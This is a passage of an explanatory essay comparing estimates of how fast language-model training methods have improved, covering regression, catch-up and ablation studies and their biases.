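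Other ways of estimating k from nearly the same evidence give quite different rates, from about 3 to 20 times a year. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date, using all the models together, gives 20 times a year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the regression has little evidence for separating their effects. Another approach fits a single line through capability and compute for all models and ignores the date when estimating k. This makes k too high, because the models with more compute also tend to have newer methods, and it lowers the estimated rate to between 2.7 and 3.5 times a year.

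As a check, Ho and colleagues also looked for direct examples of falling compute. They found the first model in a narrow band of capability, then followed later models in the band that each used less compute than any before them. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed fell by a median of about 10 times a year, with individual bands ranging from 2 to 400 times. Comparisons over short intervals can mislead. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Progress at that rate would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year, so it is much more likely that xAI had used its compute less efficiently.

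Developers may tune their models to popular tests, but this seems to distort the estimates less than many people fear. Such tuning should make capability look higher on tests whose results developers publish than on other tests. Ho and colleagues found a difference of only 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and wasn't statistically significant. This is some reassurance about tuning to particular tests, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks in general resemble real work.

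### The least compute needed so far

The direct comparison was only a check in that study. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He thinks it odd to set direct comparison aside for lack of data when the preferred estimate of k rests on only 12 models.

He says the method measures *catch-up progress*, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how quickly better methods raise the best ability that developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be faster because, once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs, learn from what its makers disclose, or simply know that the goal is achievable. A government can use the catch-up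 rate to estimate how soon many organisations will be able to build today's best models, but the rate is much less useful for forecasting how good the best models will be next year.

Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and corrected some of them. He set thresholds at every five points of the index. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line is the yearly rate of catch-up at that threshold. The main analysis covers models from March 2023 to September 2025.

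| Index score to reach | Models setting a new low for compute | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16 times a year. Scher also averaged the logarithmic slopes, using weights he chose by judgement and zero weight for scores of 50 and above, and got 57 times a year. MIRI summarises these two figures as "16×–60×".

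The higher figure depends heavily on one row, the threshold of 45. That row starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed the threshold with far less. Without this row, the weighted average would be about 25 instead of 57. A commenter on Scher's post blamed Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for the result, so Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Removing Grok 3 doesn't solve the problem at 45 because the line through the remaining models, all released within about seven months, is still extremely steep.

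Scher tested how much single models matter by removing each record-setting model in turn. The rate changed moderately in most rows. In the row for a score of 10, which has only three such models, it ranged from about 1.2 times a year to 10 million times a year, depending on which one he removed. The median rate also depends on which compute estimates are included, rising from 13 times a year with only the best-documented ones to 70 with every model that has any estimate.

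Errors in the compute figures bias the estimated rate upward, because the method always selects the lowest value. If Epoch AI overestimates a model's compute, the model usually drops off the line and the error doesn't affect the estimate. If it underestimates the compute, the model becomes a new record and steepens the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200 times a year because of wrong compute figures for two models. He corrected the obvious mistakes, but ordinary noise in the figures still raises the estimate.

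The index may also exaggerate progress, since it favours recent kinds of task, such as using software tools, that nobody was training models for two years earlier. For reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before answering, Scher used the score at the highest effort setting, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is really a shift to more compute when the model runs. He doesn't consider this a serious problem for his purpose, because a dangerous task usually costs little compared with what a malicious group can afford. But the estimate is incomplete for anyone interested in the total cost of a capability.

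He also compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But he chose both models because they were near the most efficient of their time, and the newer one ran in reasoning mode. Before post-training, the two were nearly equal in ability.

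Scher weighed this evidence with earlier studies and guessed that catch-up progress was 20 times a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and he predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times less. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10^23, about 13 times less, so the two disagreed little in practice. Judging either forecast requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the mix of benchmarks over time.

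### The estimates side by side

Two further results are closer to the older figure of 3. Epoch AI lists *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, among published estimates, at 3 times a year with a 95% interval from 2 to 40. This estimate is also statistical and mostly reflects pre-training.

Ho's essay also compares two OpenAI models released about five years apart, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho used other GPT models without reasoning training to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same gain. The estimate implies algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison is easy to follow and doesn't need hundreds of noisy data points, but it covers only one pair of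 models on one exam, and gpt-oss-20b had reasoning training that GPT-3 lacked.

Ho's best guess for the rate is around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. He says this estimate could change from one day to the next.

The table gives all rates as yearly factors, converted from halving times where a study reports those. Some intervals express statistical error within one equation, some are just the spread between different choices of data, and the ones Scher and Ho give for their overall guesses are personal judgements. Several of the estimates could be off by more than the errors shown because of selection bias, which arises when developers with better methods also tend to use more compute or less.

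| Study | Period | Stage of training | Method | Estimate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Full training of image models | Retraining to a fixed accuracy | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Full training of image models | Statistical equation | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | Statistical equation | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with updated data |
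| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Slope from model families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Falling compute within capability bands | 10× (median) | 2–400× (range of results) |
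| Scher, measured | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | Least compute to reach each score | 16× (median); 57× (weighted) | Mostly 10–100× under other data choices |
| Scher, overall guess | 2023–2026 | Mostly pre-training | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | – | Mostly pre-training | Statistical equation | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, in Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 2020–2025 | Mostly pre-training | One pair of models at equal compute | 2–5× | None given |
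| Ho's overall guess, in the same Epoch AI essay | Recent years | All stages | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

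## Why do the estimates differ so widely?

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A rate for loss on old Wikipedia articles need not match a rate for catching up on recent benchmarks. But estimates also differ widely within single studies. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used the same benchmark scores to produce central estimates ranging from 4 to 20 times a year, depending on which family of models they used to estimate the effect of compute.

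### Compute and time rise together

To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, an analyst needs cases where one changed without the other. Researchers can create such cases in some older fields. Ho and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software had helped about as much as hardware. But nobody has trained a 2012 language model with the compute of 2023, so the released models mostly show the combined effect of better methods and more compute.

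A made-up dataset of four models illustrates the difficulty:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 0 | 10^22 FLOP | 10 |
| B | Year 1 | 10^23 FLOP | 20 |
| C | Year 2 | 10^24 FLOP | 30 |
| D | Year 3 | 10^25 FLOP | 40 |

Suppose the score rises by *a* points for each tenfold increase in compute and by *b* points for each year of better methods. Between one model and the next, compute rises tenfold, a year passes and the score rises 10 points, so *a* + *b* must equal 10. Any pair of values that adds up to 10 fits every score exactly, but different pairs imply different rates of software progress. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 0, methods didn't improve. If both are 5, a year of better methods is worth a tenfold increase in compute, so software progress is 10 times a year. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 8, it is 10^(8/2), or 10,000 times a year.

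Now suppose that model D used only 10^24 FLOP, the same as C, and scored 35. The extra 5 points must come from the year between them, so *b* is 5, *a* is also 5, and the rate is 10 times a year. But this answer depends on D's score. If D had scored 33, the rate would be 10^(3/7), or about 2.7 times a year. If it had scored 37, the rate would be 10^(7/3), or about 215.

Real datasets have many more models, but a few of them can still have a large effect. In one check for the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues counted a text again for each pass a model made over it in training. They didn't know the number of passes for about 90 models. The estimated rate was about 2.5 times a year if they assumed a single pass for these models, and about 11 times a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 380, if they dropped them. They regard the two results as broadly consistent because the intervals overlap, but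 an interval that wide would overlap with almost any plausible estimate.

### Developers know how good their methods are

More data would reduce that kind of noise, but it wouldn't remove the selection bias discussed in Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The equation in the 2024 study makes efficiency depend only on the date, which implies that everyone who trains a model on the same day has equally good methods. Taken literally, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than a university.

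Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a developer is ahead of or behind the average for its time. The effective amount of training data becomes:

D_eff = D × e^(g × t + ε)

As before, D is the number of training tokens, t is time in years and g is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency. To keep the algebra short, he assumes a model with unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss, which gives:

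ln L = ln B − β ln D − βg × t − βε

An analyst knows the loss L, the data D and the date t, but not ε. A regression on the known quantities should give a coefficient of β on ln D and βg on t, and dividing the second by the first gives the rate g. This works if ε is unrelated to D. But developers usually test their methods in small experiments before deciding how large a run to pay for, so their choice of D probably depends on ε.

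If developers with better methods also use more data, their lower loss has two causes, and the regression credits both to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, so data looks more valuable than it is. A year of better methods then appears equivalent to a smaller increase in data, and the estimated rate is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, the error goes the other way. In symbols:

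sign(bias in g) = −sign(Cov(ln D, ε))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Whitfill's proof assumes that datasets grow over time, that more data and better methods both help, and that any negative link between D and ε isn't too strong.

The proof also gives the size of the error. Let s be the yearly growth of ln D, and let c be the amount by which ε rises with ln D among models of the same date. The regression then gives:

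estimated g = (g − c × s) / (1 + c)

It is hard to say whether c is positive or negative, and Whitfill gives a reason for each. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both take good engineering. But a company with better methods may not need a large run. If Anthropic can beat xAI's best model with a modest amount of data, and only wants to have the leading model, it has no reason to pay for more. A commenter on Scher's post about catch-up progress gives a similar example, saying that many people think the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If that pattern is common, regressions overstate progress.

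Whitfill used simulations to test the size of the effect. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, set the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year, and generated losses from his equation. He then varied the correlation between ε and ln D, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression's estimate of progress was 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so the true factor of about 1.6 a year was estimated as about 1.2 or 2.5.

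Both results fit the formula above if s is about 0.95 and c is about 0.25 or −0.25. These values mean that datasets in the study grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year, and that a developer with twice as much data as a rival at the same date had methods that were roughly 20% more efficient or 15% less efficient. Differences of that size between companies are plausible. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he let developers differ.

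### Is the published rate nine times too high?

Whitfill also looked for signs of this bias in the published results. Hoffmann and colleagues, and researchers who later replicated their work, trained models with the same methods on different amounts of data, so selection can't affect the comparison. They estimated β at about 0.37. In the 2024 study of released models, the estimate was only about 0.04. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, an estimate nine times too low would make the rate about nine times too high.

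The factor of nine applies to the growth rate, not to the yearly multiple. Progress of 3 times a year is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. A ninth of that is about 0.12, which gives a yearly multiple of e^0.12, or about 1.13. The compute needed for a given loss would then fall by about 11% a year instead of by two thirds.

Ho and colleagues had noticed the low exponent themselves and attributed it to the range of their data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls slowly as compute grows, with an exponent of about 0.05, while Hoffmann and colleagues found much higher exponents. The two curves have similar slopes over most of the range that the data cover and separate clearly only below about 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP and above about 10^22 FLOP, so models between those limits can't be used to determine which exponent is right.

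Irreducible loss may also matter. The formula that gives 0.37 includes it as a term, E, but the main version of the 2024 equation leaves it out. Suppose a model's loss is 3, of which 2 is irreducible. If more data halves the remaining 1, total loss falls to 2.5. An equation without E has to fit this 17% fall in total loss instead of the 50% fall in reducible loss, so its exponent will be smaller. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding E barely changed their exponents. But their fit put E at about zero, which can't be right for human text, so the check isn't very informative. If the missing E is the cause, the published rate may still be about right, because it is the ratio of the measured effects of time and data, and leaving out E shrinks both in about the same proportion.

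Selection bias alone almost certainly can't explain the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. It would require c to be about −0.9, meaning that a developer with twice the data had methods only about half as efficient. A bias that large would also distort the coefficient on time, which the ninefold correction doesn't adjust. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, correcting the published growth in data efficiency with Whitfill's formula would give a negative true rate, meaning that methods were rapidly getting worse. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a "first-pass" argument and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

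In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho nonetheless concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and mentions the possible ninefold error. He still thinks progress is several times a year, partly because different approaches all point to rapid progress. That agreement would be more convincing if the approaches had independent weaknesses. According to Whitfill, the problem affects nearly every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from released models, because developers chose how much compute those models used. The simulation, which is the better guide to how much this matters, suggests that a moderate correlation could roughly double the growth rate or cut it by more than half, and there isn't yet good evidence for which.

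### Harder targets give faster rates

Studies that measure the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability have to choose that level. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how much the choice matters for image recognition. AlexNet's single best guess was correct for about 63% of images, compared with about 87% for the best models of 2021 without additional training data.

| Accuracy to reach | Time for required compute to halve | Equivalent yearly fall |
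|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | About 250,000× |

The halving time varies by about a factor of ten, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. For targets from 60% to 84%, the rate changes by less than a factor of two. The rate becomes absurd only when the target is at the limit of what anyone had achieved.

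This is because their equation predicts accuracy by multiplying a compute term by a data term, each between 0 and 1. With their central estimates, the data term for AlexNet's training set was about 0.86 in 2012, so predicted accuracy could not exceed about 86% however much compute a developer used. Near such a ceiling, a small improvement in methods can save an enormous amount of compute, and above it the old methods can't reach the target at all. The measured rate of progress is therefore likely to be higher at the frontier of ability than at a level models passed years ago, even for the same improvement in methods.

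In language modelling, the choice of target can affect the estimate simply because few models perform close to any one target. As a rough check on their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match three well-known models. It fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, 4.1 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for DeepMind's Gopher. The difficulty of the target can't explain the gap between Megatron-LM and GPT-2, because the ranges of loss that counted as a match overlap. A small shift in the range brought in different models and more than doubled the estimated rate.

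### What is extra compute worth?

The 2025 study based on benchmark scores avoids choosing a target, but its result depends on k, the capability gained from extra compute alone. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and data. This deals with the problem that compute and methods improve together. It also deals with much of Whitfill's objection to the estimated slope, because one developer's methods are the same throughout a family. However, the estimate is based on only three families.

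The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If k is 0.20, as in the LLaMA 2 family, an old recipe would need e^(0.55/0.20), or about 16, times as much compute to gain that much. Actual compute grew about 5 times a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 for software. If k is 0.12, as in the LLaMA 3.1 family, the same gain would take about 98 times as much compute, leaving a factor of about 20. The study's own results for these families are 4 and 20. Both calculations use the same capability scores and compute growth, so they differ only because of the slope, k.

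The low slope for LLaMA 3.1 means its small models did unusually well for their compute, or its large ones unusually badly. Distillation could produce this pattern, since a small model that learned from a larger one would score higher than its own training compute predicts. But Ho and colleagues know of no evidence that Meta distilled the smaller models, so the low slope remains unexplained.

### Lines through a few models

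Tracking the models that reach a given score with the least compute doesn't require an estimate of k. But the trend lines are fitted to only a few models, and converting a fall in compute over a few weeks or months into a yearly rate magnifies any error.

The largest rate in Scher's results, 30,000 times a year for a score of 45, comes from six models released over less than seven months. The fitted line fell by a factor of a little over 300 in that time, which becomes 30,000 when extended to a full year. The rates for scores of 50, 55 and 60 each come from two models released five to eight weeks apart. At a score of 50, the second model used only about 7% less compute than the first, a difference well within the likely error of the compute estimates. These three rates count towards Scher's median but not his weighted average, and dropping them would leave the median at about 16 or 17 times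 a year. This is a good reason to prefer the median to the weighted average of 57.

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used a fifth as much compute. A fivefold drop in a month compounds to 5^12, or over 200 million, over a year. If OpenAI had released the same model two months later, the yearly rate would have been 5^4, or 625. A rate that depends so heavily on the release date is a poor measure of how fast methods improve.

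Differences between developers can also skew the estimates. If the first company to reach a score used its compute inefficiently, a more efficient rival can match it with far less, even if neither company's methods have improved. The commenter on Scher's post suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher agreed that missing models could distort the results. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, but he left it out because he had no good estimate of its compute. Starting from o1 would have made the line for a score of 45 less steep.

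### Is compute or software the main source of progress?

Because the estimates differ so much, researchers can agree on how fast compute is growing and still disagree about whether compute or software contributes more. Since effective compute is a product of the two, taking logarithms turns it into a sum, which makes it possible to calculate a share for each. If compute grows 5 times a year and software progress is r times a year, then:

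software's share = ln r / (ln r + ln 5)

| Software progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13× | 5.7× | 7% |
| 3× | 15× | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 59% |

The figure of 1.13 is the usual estimate after the full ninefold correction, and 10 is Ho's best guess for all stages of training. Compute matters more than software if the rate is below 5, and less if it is higher. The evidence for the individual rates is too weak to show whether the true rate is above or below 5.

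The share of progress credited to better algorithms also depends on which models are compared. In Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image recognition, better algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later model trained on far more photographs. An overall share averages over periods when developers relied on quite different sources of improvement.

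A more basic problem is that when the two inputs interact, the share of progress credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose developers increase compute 100-fold and also adopt a new method, which multiplies effective compute by 2 at the old amount of compute but by 20 at the new amount. Effective compute rises 2,000-fold in total, whichever change is counted first. If compute is counted first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the method contributes 20, so software gets 39% of the logarithmic growth. If the method is counted first, it contributes only 2 and compute contributes 1,000, so software gets 9%.

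The Shapley method would average the two orders and give software 24%. This divides credit fairly, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the extra compute. About 30% of the growth, a factor of 10, needed both the method and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the most important inventions in language modelling work this way, so developers have to keep increasing compute to get the full gain from them. The measured rate of progress then also depends on which old method an analyst uses for comparison.

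Compute also influences which methods researchers discover. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that comparing old and new methods doesn't show what caused progress. If the price of compute had never fallen, the commenter says, most of the clever inventions would not have happened, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them. The size of this effect is uncertain, since researchers test many ideas in runs far smaller than the largest ones. But if it is substantial, a software share of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the growth would continue if compute stopped growing.

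## Do the gains come from many inventions or from a few that grow with scale?

Software progress could come from hundreds of small inventions that each save some compute at any model size, or from a few whose savings grow as developers train larger models. If a few inventions account for most of the progress, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the last important discovery, as long as developers keep adding compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested these explanations by rebuilding old and new methods and training them side by side, to see how much they could account for of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

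The older design, the LSTM, carries information forward in a fixed-size memory, while the newer Transformer can draw on every earlier token directly.

### Taking a modern Transformer apart

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, called an ablation, they replaced one component with an older equivalent, retrained the model, and compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. They tried at least three learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) for each version, so that a setting chosen for the modern model wouldn't disadvantage the older component.

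| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network | Normalising after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

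None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times more efficient than the Retro one, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33. The modern Transformer was also 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM at this loss, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. Both predictions were about 2.7 times too high, so most of the shortfall in the LSTM comparison comes from the same four components.

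Their explanation is that the parts of a good design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping engines would exaggerate how much engines have improved. But the size of this effect is uncertain. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times more efficient than the Retro one, which is much closer to 3.55.

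They took the gains they hadn't tested from other studies: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 between what they could find in small models and the 22,000 they were trying to explain.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

Next they trained each design at a range of sizes, all on the same collection of web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, which they estimated at 1.9, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

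The reason is that loss falls faster with compute for a Transformer than for an LSTM. Suppose the loss above the irreducible part is a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with a smaller amount C′ when:

a·C^(−p) = b·C′^(−q)

Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/q) · C^(p/q). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

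If the exponents p and q are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. An invention that changes only the constant b therefore gives a fixed gain, while one that changes the exponent is a *scale-dependent improvement*.

| Design | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

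Most of the change in the exponent came with the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. Years of later refinements moved it only from 0.089 to 0.093. The optimiser made little difference either, since Transformers trained with SGD improved with compute at about the same rate as those trained with AdamW.

The formula above expresses the gain in terms of the old method's compute. To ask how much compute an LSTM would need to match a particular Transformer, the gain has to be written in terms of the Transformer's compute, C′:

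gain = (a/b)^(1/p) · C′^(q/p − 1)

With the rounded values for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, this gives:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× |
| 10^18 | 6 × 10^19 | 60× |
| 10^20 | 3 × 10^22 | 280× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400× |

The gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. If the old method's compute is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the first formula gives a gain of only about 230. Both answers are correct, but they apply to different points on the designs' curves.

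### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text, and it required no new design. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, with N growing in proportion to C^0.73 and D to C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at roughly the same rate. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, so researchers call the two rules Kaplan scaling and Chinchilla scaling.

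The rules give very different models at large budgets. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula used by Gundlach and colleagues gives one with about 6 billion parameters, trained on 370 billion tokens.

They calculated this gain rather than training models to measure it. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to predict the loss for each choice, then worked out how much less compute the Chinchilla rule needs to reach the Kaplan model's loss. By their equation, the rules are about equally good near 10^19 FLOP. The saving is about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24. The calculation assumes that the formula is right at all these scales.

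The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error lasted for two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

### Rebuilding the gain at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute frontier of 2023 and multiplied three gains:

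| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent improvements | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

In an earlier version of their work, from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930, a figure they have since revised. The factor of 2.6 is roughly the product of the 1.33-fold gain from the Retro to the modern Transformer and the assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. On this account, progress came mainly from one new architecture and one corrected rule, both of which became more valuable every year as compute grew.

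The same inventions help much less with training small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the period could be as little as 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain that hardware would make in ten years if its efficiency doubled every two years.

### The rate depends on the old method

This makes any yearly rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time but never changing its methods. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, a figure that follows from the fitted exponents if compute grows about 3.5-fold each year. Its gain over a dense Transformer, which uses every parameter for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so the growth is 0%.

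Both figures are correct. The first shows that an LSTM falls further behind as models grow, and the second shows that the company has discovered nothing new. A forecaster who takes the 63% as a rate of invention would expect new methods to keep arriving at that pace, even though the company in this example discovered none.

How much this affected the published rate of about 3 times a year is harder to establish. The 2024 equation of Ho and colleagues included the Transformer as a fixed compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. If the real gain rises with compute, the equation's estimate of progress over time may include some of that rise. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that the error would arise so simply, because the data contain many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute. If methods hadn't improved, later models would do no better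 than earlier ones with the same compute, and the regression should in principle detect that, although its results are very noisy.

### How far can small experiments be stretched?

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho objects that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results over five orders of magnitude to reach the largest training runs. He finds scale dependence plausible but doesn't consider the case a "slam-dunk", partly because the exponents might change with scale. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, at eight orders of magnitude. The largest LSTM that Gundlach's team trained used only about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND approximation, and an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer.

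Over such a distance, a small error in an exponent has a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%. When they kept the predicted loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, so that the curve still agreed with the experiments, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the constant, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that contradict the measured losses. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a few changes dominate than it is for the total of 3,360.

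The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001, far smaller than 25%. But these errors measure only how well a line fits these particular runs, and a better-tuned LSTM could have a different line. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each design at each of 11 sizes, then extended the pattern in the best rates to other sizes. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Better tuning has changed a comparison like this before. Researchers long believed that the optimiser SGD was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

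The LSTM had only one layer, but a two-layer version did worse at every size tested, and its loss fell more slowly with compute. The LSTM also omitted dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because it raised the loss of one small model from 5.9 to 6.5. These checks make the baseline reasonable at the sizes tested, but they can't show which LSTM would be best with a hundred million times more compute.

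Another limitation is that every model read passages of only 128 tokens. Passages this short give the Transformer little chance to benefit from distant text, so the experiments may understate its advantage on the long passages that large models read.

The reconstructed total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, better tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small inventions could explain the difference. But it may not need explaining, because their total is equivalent to progress of about 2.1 times a year, which is within the original 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3 for the 2024 estimate. Because that interval is so wide, the rough agreement between the two totals doesn't confirm either one.

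### Do other inventions depend on scale?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known inventions by whether they help equally at all scales or mainly at large ones. They estimated the Transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The basic Transformer did at least as well as the best earlier system with 23 times less compute, and a larger one matched a different system with 52 times less. At those sizes, Gundlach and colleagues' curves predict gains of about 90 and 175 times over an LSTM. The comparison is loose, because the task was translation and one of the comparison systems was a convolutional network, but it suggests the extrapolated gains could be several times too high.

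Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own tests on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

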